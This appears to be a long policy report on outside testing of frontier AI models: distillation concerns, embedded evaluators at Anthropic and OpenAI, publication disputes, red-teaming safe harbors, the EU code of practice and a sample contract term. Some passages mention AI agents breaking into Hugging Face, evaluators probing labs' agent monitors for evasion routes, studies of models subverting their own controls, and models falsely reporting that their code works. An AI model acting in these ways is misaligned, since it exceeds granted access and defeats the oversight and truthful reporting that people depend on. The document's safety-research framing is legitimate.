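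In its February post on distillation, Anthropic announces no exemption for evaluators and promises only to develop countermeasures that don't degrade the service for legitimate customers. Toner told the Senate that people largely regard academic distillation as legitimate, provided the researchers aren't trying to build commercial rivals. Anthropic's contract is stricter and requires permission to train any model on Claude's answers. General acceptance of academic distillation also won't stop an automated filter from blocking a request.

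It is harder to establish whether these defences have blocked a real evaluator. Anthropic reported no such case in its February post, but it would have little reason to publicise one. Its false-alarm rate covers all customers, so a small group such as evaluators could be wrongly flagged far more often without affecting the figure. Khilar's experiment used simulated groups, so it shows only that such mistakes are possible. Anthropic and OpenAI could clear this up by publishing how many research accounts they have suspended and later restored.

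### Which limits does the argument support?

The evidence supports a ban on using answers to train competing models and a cap on how many answers one organisation can collect, because copying a model depends on training on many of its answers. The evidence also gives developers a fair reason to ask who is behind a very large evaluation and what will happen to the saved answers.

Small safety tests produce much less useful material for distillation than distillation campaigns do. In the 2025 joint exercise, OpenAI's jailbreak test sent Claude about 1,200 disguised requests, roughly as many as the Alibaba campaign sent in 35 seconds at its peak. Many of the replies in such a test are refusals, which don't help train another model to write software or find security flaws.

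Developers could object that even a few very good answers can still be useful for distillation. Interconnects mentions that prominent early research on reasoning models built on Gemini. But that is a reason to withhold full reasoning from unknown testers, who can still check whether the model refuses a dangerous request. A rival could also split a copying campaign into many small "tests". An organisation-wide cap would deal with that if the rival uses its own name, and a ban on testing would be no more effective than the cap against a rival that hides its identity.

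OpenAI's definition of adversarial distillation is broader than these concerns require. It includes the unauthorised use of a model's outputs to "help train, reproduce, or improve another model". Read literally, this covers a lab that sees GPT refuse a request its own model answered, and then changes its model to refuse it too. The safety argument against distillation is that it spreads capabilities without safeguards, but this lab would be adding a safeguard.

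Distillation is an even weaker reason to restrict publishing. Nobody can train a useful model on a finding that Claude gave harmful help with 12 of 200 requests. A developer has a better case for asking testers not to publish thousands of complete answers, but testers can address that concern by publishing only the scores, the method and a few examples.

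## Access by agreement for outside evaluators in 2026

A developer that worries about copying can choose testers who don't build competing models. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI let several such evaluators work inside their companies and see material that customers can't buy and rivals are unlikely to get. In return, the developers kept some control over what the evaluators could publish.

### Why evaluators wanted to work inside

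Until recently, evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. A developer's staff often use a model long before the public does, and a misaligned model could do serious harm in that time, for instance by corrupting the training of its successor. The danger also depends on whether the company monitors every use of the model and how it responds to alarms, neither of which a tester can see through an API account.

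Apollo points to the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The problem arose well before there was a final version to test. Apollo had an interest in the argument because it wanted to become an embedded evaluator, but the example is a good one.

In September Anthropic pledged to give evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

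### The dispute over publication

OpenAI's earlier contracts gave it a veto over what outside assessors published. The excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) require assessors to get written approval before publishing anything, and treat unreleased models' answers as confidential. OpenAI said it checked reports for confidentiality and accuracy. METR and Apollo both published reports after such reviews, but publication depended on OpenAI's approval.

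In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported on 13 October that both companies had nevertheless sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Its two anonymous sources said the companies feared that embedded evaluators could take trade secrets to rivals. The precautions under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time.

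According to Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, the sources said that both labs still wanted strict control on 5 October, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish. It kept the right to review and approve reports by new firms while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports. It usually removed confidential details, and evaluators could disclose that it had made large cuts.

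Anthropic's reply confirms part of the story, because a right to sign off a report is a form of editorial control. The fear of leaks is still reasonable, because an evaluator that moves between labs learns how each trains its models, and even a careful evaluator can have security problems. METR's *Updates* lists two incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole an API key for public models and later probed METR's public systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

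Trade secrets are harder to separate from evidence about safety. Another source told Reuters that they can overlap, which leads to arguments and redactions. For example, the amount of computing power used in a training run is useful to a competitor, but it also helps an evaluator judge how quickly a developer's models are improving.

### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team. Six METR staff got company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR staff as they would with colleagues.

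Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

METR had been working at Anthropic since 12 August to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for just over eleven weeks. METR held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. It accepted no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data.

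In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

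METR says Anthropic's right covers "any non-public information", which is much broader than the categories Anthropic had announced three weeks earlier. METR started the assessment in August, so older terms may have applied. If the new terms applied, the categories were not narrow in practice.

The redacted evidence matters because the estimate is so uncertain. METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. That range runs from very little change to Anthropic making almost three years of its former progress in a year. Readers can't tell which end of it the redacted evidence supports.

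A committee of the UK House of Commons asked Anthropic about the redactions. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the unredacted report but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

METR did publish criticism of Anthropic, however. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the private version, which METR read, was less definite, with a central estimate just below two and a note that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

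In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's private estimate was less reassuring than its public one, and a rival could have tested Claude through the API all summer without learning this.

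Some critics doubt that METR is independent enough for this work. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some such employees. An accountant with similar ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has.

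Money is less of a concern for METR, which is funded by donations. According to its fundraising page, it can't accept donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies. In August it reported around $71 million in commitments over six months. METR therefore doesn't depend on Anthropic's money, but it could no longer do this kind of work if Anthropic withdrew access. The November reports are some evidence that METR will risk annoying Anthropic anyway.

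Anthropic has a different arrangement with Faculty, the AI arm of the consulting firm Accenture. In September, it named Faculty its first embedded evaluator. According to The Next Web, Anthropic pays Faculty and admitted in the announcement that this was not how evaluation should work.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November. Apollo Research and METR were already well-known evaluators. Transluce is a nonprofit lab that studies how models behave, and Goodfire is an interpretability company.

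Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts at a task. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says it will judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception.

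The table compares these agreements with METR's at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | Scope | Independence | Payment | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices, with employee-like access | Chooses what to publish; some staff have social ties to AI companies | None for the August–October assessment; free tokens | No veto. Anthropic can require redactions in set categories, and METR can comment on them. |
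| Apollo at OpenAI | Subversion by models during training, testing and internal use | Has done joint research with OpenAI | OpenAI's 2025 policy was to offer all assessors payment, which they could decline | Two reports. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. |
| METR at OpenAI | One large training run; a second project on monitoring is planned | Sets its own priorities within the agreed run | METR is funded by donations | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. |
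| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's alignment tests, for six weeks from early December | OpenAI approves the staff; Transluce can appeal to a board committee | None; OpenAI covers computing costs | Transluce controls the text but can't publish results on internal-only models. |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers | Same 2025 policy as for Apollo | Publishes findings as the work proceeds. |

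These terms are better than those in OpenAI's 2025 contracts because the evaluators no longer need approval for a whole report. They can also tell readers when OpenAI's restrictions have affected their conclusions. Transluce will report what access it asked for and whether OpenAI granted it.

Transluce is not allowed to publish results about internal-only models, which is a serious gap. OpenAI will let it test at least one such model, but the public will read only about models already on sale, even though much of the case for embedded evaluation concerns what happens before release. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete findings. That helps if the committee acts on them, but if it doesn't, outsiders won't be able to tell whether it should have.

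Apollo also faces limits on publishing what it learns in conversation. If an OpenAI engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week, for example, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from having gossip published, but it also gives the company influence over evidence that exists only in employees' memories.

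OpenAI wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, a principle it had already announced in September, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). Delaying publication makes sense for a working jailbreak or a gap in the company's monitoring, which attackers could exploit. The delay is harder to justify for a finding that a model tends to deceive people, since OpenAI may not be able to fix that in a few weeks, and customers could benefit from the warning.

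Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers consider the programme far short of what OpenAI promised. Mowshowitz agrees, though he welcomes the choice of evaluators and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to do this. He thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

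### Testing without an agreement

Most benchmarking needs no special agreement. The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Bot Mutiny reports that METR's figures for Anthropic came from Anthropic's own version of that index. Anthropic therefore relies on outside benchmarking to measure its progress.

Artificial Analysis compares models on ability, speed and price. Both it and Vals AI tested Fable 5 in the few days before the export controls took it offline. The model ranked 94th on one of Vals AI's tests, a set of science questions.

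These groups presumably bought access like other customers, and Vals AI published a result that Anthropic would not have chosen to publicize. This is good evidence that terms of service don't stop outside testing. The standard contracts of Anthropic and OpenAI don't mention benchmarks, and none of these testers sells a competing model. The developers therefore have little reason to object, and they would look bad if they did.

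But benchmarks like these mostly give models ordinary questions and tasks, so they don't show that someone could spend a month trying to get Claude to help with a terrorist attack without losing the account. To do that, a tester needs permission or a developer willing to overlook the breach of its terms.

Ordinary access makes tests easier for others to repeat than embedded work does. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that repeatable tests and expertise matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Another team with the same tasks and an API account could repeat a benchmark while the model remains on sale, but no outsider can repeat METR's assessment at Anthropic because the evidence is private.

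Open-weight models give testers more freedom still, because testers don't need permission and can even retrain a model to see how dangerous someone could make it. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss, but it asked outside assessors to review the experiments rather than repeat them. OpenAI said the work needed infrastructure and expertise that few organisations outside the major labs have. Testers may therefore need a larger budget than a university can provide.

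### Can evaluators replace rivals?

An evaluator that several labs trust can examine material they would not show one another. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' full reasoning, and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public information could appear in the public report.

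METR has also tested the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their AI agents by trying to evade them. One of its staff spent three weeks on Anthropic's system in early 2026, and METR reported a similar exercise at OpenAI in October with someone from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. An evaluator who has seen one lab's mistakes knows what to look for at the next. No lab would give a competitor this access, because the competitor would learn how to evade its security.

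Comparing labs can also change a conclusion. When METR included models from all developers in its analysis of Anthropic's progress, the estimated speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations, neither of which would have been visible in Anthropic's figures alone: Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

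Precautions against leaks could weaken this advantage. If evaluators at one lab can't work at another at the same time, a small organisation has to divide its experts between labs or choose one. OpenAI's protocols also include cool-off periods. Such rules make it harder for evaluators to carry trade secrets to a competitor, but they also slow the spread of useful experience.

A rival team's experience and computing budget would still help a lot in attacking a released model. The team can also compare the results with its own unreleased models, and it has less reason to be polite because it doesn't need the other developer to invite it back. In the 2025 joint evaluation, the two labs brought different tests and found different faults. METR's two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic could do valuable work, but they couldn't match the research department of a company like OpenAI.

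Independent evaluators are therefore a good substitute for rivals in examining a developer's internal systems. They are probably a better choice, because they can see more and have less to gain from exaggerating a fault. They are only a partial substitute in red teaming, where having many testers and fresh ideas matters more.

The developers also decide whom to invite and which questions to ask. OpenAI's four agreements all concern alignment, safeguards or the internal workings of models, and Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks. Agreements about deceptive models don't help someone who studies whether a chatbot discriminates against job applicants or how it treats a distressed teenager. OpenAI screens each member of Transluce's team for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which would rule out almost anyone from a competing lab.

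Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a developer's decisions. Researchers without an invitation have only the standard terms, under which they could lose their accounts for an unauthorised jailbreak.

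## Safe-harbor terms: what they say and what they would change

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (March 2024), Longpre, Kapoor and 21 colleagues asked AI companies for two promises to protect testers who have no special agreement with a developer. A company offering a legal safe harbor would not sue people over good-faith research, and one offering a technical safe harbor would not suspend their accounts for it. Others have since taken up parts of the idea, though apparently without rival labs in mind.

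### Seven companies' policies in early 2024

The researchers compared seven companies' policies. All seven had usage rules, and the researchers found that such rules generally prohibited tests for the most sensitive flaws. The companies that promised not to sue mostly limited the promise to traditional security research, such as finding a way into someone else's account.

| Company | Promise not to sue | Explained how it enforced its rules | Gave users reasons | Allowed appeals |
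|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research and some academic safety research | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | Security research, at its sole discretion | Yes | No | No |
| Meta | Security research, at its sole discretion | Little or nothing | No | No |
| Google | None | Little or nothing | In part | No |
| Inflection | None | Little or nothing | In part | Yes |
| Midjourney | None | Little or nothing | No | Yes |
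| Cohere | None, but it allowed stress tests if testers reported harmful results | Little or nothing | No | No |

OpenAI added academic safety research to its safe-harbor promise in January 2024, after seeing a draft of the paper. Anthropic and Meta kept the right to decide alone whether a researcher had acted in good faith. That discretion makes their promises least reliable after a researcher finds something embarrassing to the company, which is when the researcher most needs protection.

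The researchers knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public-interest research, with Midjourney doing so most often. They withheld most of the details to protect the people involved, so outsiders can't judge whether the suspended testers had behaved reasonably.

The paper describes one case, in which Reid Southen, an artist and co-author, found that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, so the cost soon reached hundreds of dollars, and it blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made new accounts hard to open. Midjourney also warned in its terms that if users knowingly infringed someone's copyright and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

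The evidence that such risks deter research comes from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues. Some researchers waited for others to test a model first and then copied their methods. Some chose milder subjects or shared their results only with close contacts. Much of the testing focused on Meta's Llama 2, which researchers could download and attack without an account, and on OpenAI's models, partly because OpenAI was often lax in enforcing its rules.

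Longpre and colleagues admit that they heard only from people who had gone ahead with safety research. Their account probably understates the problem because it leaves out the most discouraged researchers, but this gap also means nobody can say how many tests never happened. The Hacking Policy Council (2024), which campaigns for legal protection for researchers, cited the large number of people who had signed a letter on the subject. The signatures show that many people were worried, but they are weaker evidence than a list of abandoned projects would be.

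### How the two promises would work

Two US laws worry testers in particular. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorisation. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets them sue people who break digital locks on copyrighted works. A company that adopted the legal safe harbor would treat a tester's research as authorised under the first law and make no claim under the second. It would also waive any of its own terms that conflicted with the research and, if someone else sued the tester, would make it known that the tester had acted in good faith.

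In return, researchers would test only the systems the company had opened to them, and would not damage those systems or invade anyone's privacy. A researcher who came across other people's data would have to stop, report it and delete all copies. Researchers would also report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If the company thought a researcher had broken these rules, it could still sue, and a court would decide.

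The safe-harbor promise would not prevent criminal prosecution. Generating certain images is a crime in some places even if the purpose is to test a filter, and only governments can change that.

The technical safe harbor is harder to run because the company has to tell researchers from criminals when both send harmful requests. The paper's solution is to have researchers register in advance. A university team testing whether a model will write racist propaganda, for example, would register its members, its API key, its timetable and the forbidden topics it will ask about. When the team's prompts set off an alarm, the company would look up the key and check that the team belongs to a recognised research institution, that the prompts match its plan, and that it has not broken the disclosure rules.

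If the company is still worried, it can suspend the account, but it has to contact the team's institution or supervisor and explain why. The team can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, and should get a decision within a fair time, such as 30 days. Losing a month would hurt a small project, but a reasoned decision is better than the form Belo's employees had to fill in when Anthropic cut them off.

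Companies might also favour friendly researchers. To prevent this, the paper suggests that universities and nonprofits vet applicants. Each would hold its own API keys, approve researchers and take responsibility for any misuse. The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US programme that shares computing resources with researchers, could help choose these organisations. The University of Michigan had already played a similar role in research on Meta's social media data.

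The paper's registration scheme would work well for people at universities. But Southen, an artist working independently, would fail the first of the three checks, so the scheme might not have prevented Southen's suspension, which is the paper's only detailed example of an unfair one.

### Later versions, and what developers offer now

*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) proposes a standard report for people who find flaws in AI systems. It would include the system, the time, the steps to reproduce the flaw and the policies it breaks. For harmful answers, the report should also include their frequency, since a model that fails once in 10,000 attempts needs different treatment from one that fails every time.

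They also propose a central office that would pass each report to every company it affects, because developers' models often share flaws, and a prompt that defeats one may defeat another. At present, a researcher might report a flaw to only one company. A rival lab that finds a flaw in Claude may well have the same flaw in its own models, which gives it a decent reason to test Claude.

Longpre and Appel propose that companies not sue researchers without evidence that they broke the rules. Like the 2024 proposal, this one is not binding until a company adopts it.

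On 20 January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes that reward people for reporting security flaws, published a safe harbor for AI research that companies can adopt. A company that adopts it promises not to take legal action over good-faith tests of its own AI systems. The company also grants limited exemptions from its terms of service and supports researchers if third parties sue them. The text builds partly on a 2022 US Justice Department policy, which CyberScoop describes as ending criminal charges over good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

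HackerOne's guidance fixes one weakness of the old promises. Under it, a company should not decide alone what counts as good faith, and it can't withdraw protection from research that has already qualified. But companies have to opt in, and the safe harbor covers only the systems they choose to list. The commitments also include no clear promise to keep a tester's account open.

Anthropic is a HackerOne customer, but HackerOne did not announce it as an adopter of the AI text. Anthropic's November 2026 rules still require prior authorisation for jailbreaks. OpenAI invites good-faith hackers to report vulnerabilities and pays them through a bug bounty, but its May 2025 business agreement banned bypassing safety measures and made no exception for research. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) accused companies of implicitly threatening to ban people who demonstrate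 flaws. The following year, the Stanford HAI brief found no comprehensive protection at any of seven leading developers.

### The copyright decision of 2024

Researchers also asked the US government for protection. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt some activities from section 1201, on the advice of the head of the Copyright Office. In the 2024 round, researchers asked for an exemption for studying biased, sexually explicit or copyright-infringing output from generative AI. Opponents replied that the wording was so broad it could cover Blu-ray players, and that it was too early to make law for a new technology. The NTIA, a federal agency that advises on telecommunications, supported an exemption, partly because academics had described the law's chilling effect on their work.

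The Librarian of Congress refused the exemption. According to the final rule in the Federal Register (2024), the harm researchers described came from companies' control of their own platforms rather than from section 1201, so an exemption would not have helped.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* explains that, in the Office's view, three common testing methods do not by themselves violate section 1201: using jailbreak prompts, getting around rate limits, and opening a new account after a ban. A company that threatened to sue over them under that law would have a weak case, but it might still have a case under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act or its own contract.

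The reasoning also supports a technical safe harbor. If the main obstacle is that companies can shut people out, a promise about account access would help more than a change in copyright law, because even a generous copyright exemption would leave developers free to close accounts. The U.S. Copyright Office took petitions until 24 August 2026 for the next round of exemptions, which would run from October 2027 to October 2030, and issued its proposed rule on 28 October.

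### The EU's code of practice

Of these schemes, only the EU's has a regulator behind it. The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that make general-purpose models, and a code of practice sets out one way to meet them. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show that it complies in some other way. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed in 2025, xAI signed only the part on safety and security, and Meta refused.

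The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. They must give "an adequate number" of independent outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model on the market. They must also provide the model's written reasoning, where it exists, and a version with as few safeguards as possible. They may not train on the test traffic without the evaluators' permission.

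The chapter then combines both safe harbors in one sentence, with a ban on "any legal or technical retaliation" over testing or publication. To keep this protection, evaluators must meet these conditions:

- They don't deliberately disrupt the model's availability without permission.
- They don't deliberately access or misuse confidential user data in breach of EU law, and if they come across such data, they take only what is necessary and delete it as soon as they can.
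- They don't deliberately use their access for anything that seriously endangers public safety.
- They don't use their findings to threaten anyone.
- They follow the company's published procedure for disclosing flaws, which can't delay publication by more than 30 business days except in unusual cases, for instance when publishing would materially increase the danger.

Thirty business days is about six weeks, roughly half the 90 days usual in security research. The shorter period seems reasonable for most findings about how a model behaves, though a difficult flaw could take longer to fix.

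The ban on retaliation appears to protect only evaluators the company admits under these rules. A student with an ordinary account and a new jailbreak would probably not qualify. The company publishes its selection criteria but chooses the evaluators itself. It also doesn't have to give them access to a model that is no riskier than an earlier one already judged safe. The chapter deals mainly with large-scale dangers, such as weapons, cyberattacks, mass manipulation and loss of control over a model, so it offers little to someone who studies bias in hiring.

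### Does any of this cover a rival?

None of these texts plainly excludes competitors. The 2024 legal promise would protect anyone who followed the rules, and it waives "any restrictions" in the company's terms that would forbid the research. Taken literally, "any restrictions" includes a competing-use clause. But the waiver covers only research done under the company's policy. The matching promise about accounts depends on membership of a recognised research institution, and a commercial lab might not count as one.

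HackerOne counts security research as good-faith only if its main purpose is to make a class of systems, or the people who use them, safer. If its AI terms follow the same principle, a lab that tested Claude's refusals and then corrected its own chatbot would have a good argument for protection, unlike a lab that wanted a chart showing its model ahead for its next launch.

In the EU code, an "independent external" evaluator must not depend on the company for money, operations or management, and must reach its conclusions freely. OpenAI could plausibly meet that test in relation to Anthropic. SpaceX, which owns xAI, would find it harder because Anthropic rents computing capacity from it. Oddly, the test guards against evaluators who might go too easy on the company, but not against competitors who might be too harsh. Anthropic could still publish criteria that exclude competitors.

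| Text | What a company has to do | Protects accounts? | Room for a rival? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues, 2024 | Nothing until it adopts the text | Yes, for registered research | Perhaps under the legal promise |
| Longpre and Appel, 2025 | Nothing until it adopts the text | Not clearly | Not addressed |
| HackerOne, 2026 | If it opts in, take no legal action over good-faith tests of its own systems | Not clearly | Perhaps, for safety research |
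| US copyright decision, 2024 | Nothing new | No | Yes, since section 1201 applies to everyone alike |
| EU code | If it signs, give chosen evaluators access and not retaliate | Yes, for those evaluators | Only if the company admits one |

### A sample term for rivals

A rival lab that wants to test openly needs a more specific term. A developer could add one like the following to its standard contract. "Tester" means any customer that registers under the term, including one that sells a competing model.

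1. The Tester may benchmark the Developer's models, evaluate their safety, try to bypass their safeguards and publish the results. The Developer's bans on building competing products and on jailbreaking do not apply to these tests. The Tester must obey the law, leave other customers' data alone and avoid disrupting the service.
2. The Tester may use scores and descriptions of flaws to improve its own models. It may not train a model on the answers it receives, or on grades that the Developer's models give. The only exception is a classifier that the Tester uses to score these tests and does not distribute.
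3. The Tester will run the tests from a separate account in its own name, at normal prices, and will use that account for nothing else. The Developer will not suspend or slow any of the Tester's accounts because of permitted tests.
4. The Tester may send up to 20,000 requests in any 30 days. The Developer will answer an application for a higher limit within ten business days and give reasons if it refuses.
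5. The Tester will report a serious flaw to the Developer 30 business days before publishing it, or less if the Developer fixes it sooner. It may tell a government agency at any time. The Developer may comment on a report but may not edit or block it. Scores alone need no notice.
6. Before testing starts, the Developer will tell the Tester about any deliberate restriction that lowers a model's performance on particular kinds of task. It will mark every answer that a filter has blocked, weakened or passed to another model.
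7. A Tester that sells its own models will let the Developer test them on the same terms.
8. An independent reviewer approved by both sides will settle any dispute about the tests within ten business days. The testing account stays open meanwhile, unless the Developer shows the reviewer evidence of copying or of immediate danger.
9. The Developer may end this permission only for all Testers at once, with 90 days' notice. Testers may still publish the results of tests they have already run.

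The seventh clause borrows the bargain in Amazon's cloud terms. A university would have nothing to offer under it and would owe nothing.

The monthly limit of 20,000 requests is a guess at a workable figure. OpenAI's jailbreak test in the 2025 joint exercise used about 1,200 requests. Its deception scenarios took 1,300 runs per model, which would add 13,000 requests if each run took ten. Both tests would fit into one month for a single model. Anthropic's study of competing values, with perhaps 75,000 queries per developer, would need a higher limit or almost four months.

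### What the term would have changed

A safe harbor for testing would not have solved Windsurf's problem. Anthropic withdrew capacity that Windsurf was supplying to its own users, and a right to test doesn't include a right to resell. Windsurf could have kept a small account to check how Claude behaved in its editor, but that would have done little for customers who wanted to write software with Claude.

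OpenAI would have gained more. Its safety prompts and its comparisons of coding and writing would have been permitted tests, and the second clause would have settled whether it could use the scores to improve GPT-5. OpenAI would still have breached the terms by having its engineers write software with Claude Code. Because the tests would have had their own account, Anthropic could have stopped the coding without stopping the tests. Anthropic said it wanted to keep testing access open anyway, so the term would mostly have let OpenAI enforce a spokesperson's promise. But OpenAI would have lost much of that protection if it had mixed both kinds of work in one account.

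In the Fable 5 case, the sixth clause would have required Anthropic to disclose the restriction but not to remove it. Anthropic described the hidden limit in its system card, but testers also needed each affected answer to be marked. For Fable 5.2, whose limits Anthropic set during training, a sufficiently detailed launch announcement would satisfy the clause.

This clause has a drawback for Anthropic, because the hidden limit was aimed at rival labs. If OpenAI's testers could see which requests triggered it, they could tell their engineers how to avoid it by rewording requests sent from another account. The volume cap slows such probing but doesn't prevent it. Still, Anthropic accepted the same risk with every customer when it promised to make the limit visible.

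After Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, it told Anthropic and then the government. The fifth clause would have allowed both disclosures.

### Objections

A dishonest rival could use the testing account to collect training data, and the developer couldn't see this. The limit of 20,000 requests a month would make it slow. A lab would need seven and a half months to match the number of exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek, and about 54 years to match MiniMax's, so false accounts would work better. A developer could also withhold the model's full reasoning from rivals. A lab caught training on the answers would have no protection, since the safe-harbor term covers only permitted tests.

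Others worry that people would use "I was only testing" to excuse dangerous requests. Longpre and colleagues argue that a safe harbor would not help malicious users, because anyone who breaks its rules loses its protection. This argument is good for lawsuits but weaker for account suspensions, because if a user has already obtained instructions for making a pathogen, a review two weeks later can't undo that.

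The danger is smaller with a leading rival lab, which has little need to jailbreak someone else's model because it can switch off the safeguards on its own. A small company whose own model contains much less knowledge poses a greater danger. For the most dangerous subjects, a developer could exclude jailbreaks from the term and leave them to a body like the UK's AI Security Institute. No term can permit what the criminal law forbids, such as generating sexual images of children.

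The term would probably cost developers little if it applied only to rivals. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety chapter assumed that 5 to 15 companies would fall under it. If 15 developers all tested one another, each would have 14 testing accounts to manage. At the limit, those accounts would send 280,000 requests a month, less than a tenth of what Anthropic says the Alibaba campaign sent on its busiest day. The testers would pay for the requests, so the developer's main expenses would be reading their reports and its share of the reviewer's fees. But the same experts warned that hundreds of models could eventually cross the EU's threshold, and there are even more universities. For them, the 2024 idea of letting trusted institutions do the vetting makes more sense than having each developer do it.

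Developers would probably resist the second clause most, because it lets rivals use test results to guide their training. Suppose a lab runs 400 programming tasks, discovers that Claude is much better than its own model at finding bugs, and then pays experts to write thousands of debugging examples. The test results help the lab decide what to spend money on, but the benefit is limited because it still has to pay for the examples. A lab that trained on Claude's answers would avoid much of that expense.

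Reciprocal testing doesn't fully compensate the lab with the best model, which has the least to learn from testing the others. That lab might agree more readily if rivals could use the results only to fix safety flaws. But some flaws affect both safety and usefulness, such as a model falsely reporting that its code works. A broader permission is also easier to apply, because a contract can't stop a lab's engineers from knowing a score that their own company has published.

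Finally, a company can withdraw a promise it made voluntarily. The ninth clause would slow this down only if it overrode other parts of the contract, such as Anthropic's right to end any customer's agreement on 30 days' notice without giving a reason. Having to pay compensation wouldn't do much to deter a developer from closing a tester's account, because Anthropic's terms limit compensation to a year's fees, which might be a few thousand dollars for a testing account. The reviewer would therefore need the power to order the account reopened.

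The EU's rules would be harder to escape, because a company that abandons the code still has duties under the AI Act. But it could try to meet them in another way, perhaps without the ban on retaliation. US researchers have no equivalent. When the Librarian of Congress refused the copyright exemption in 2024, she urged Congress to take up the wider question of AI research, according to the Federal Register.
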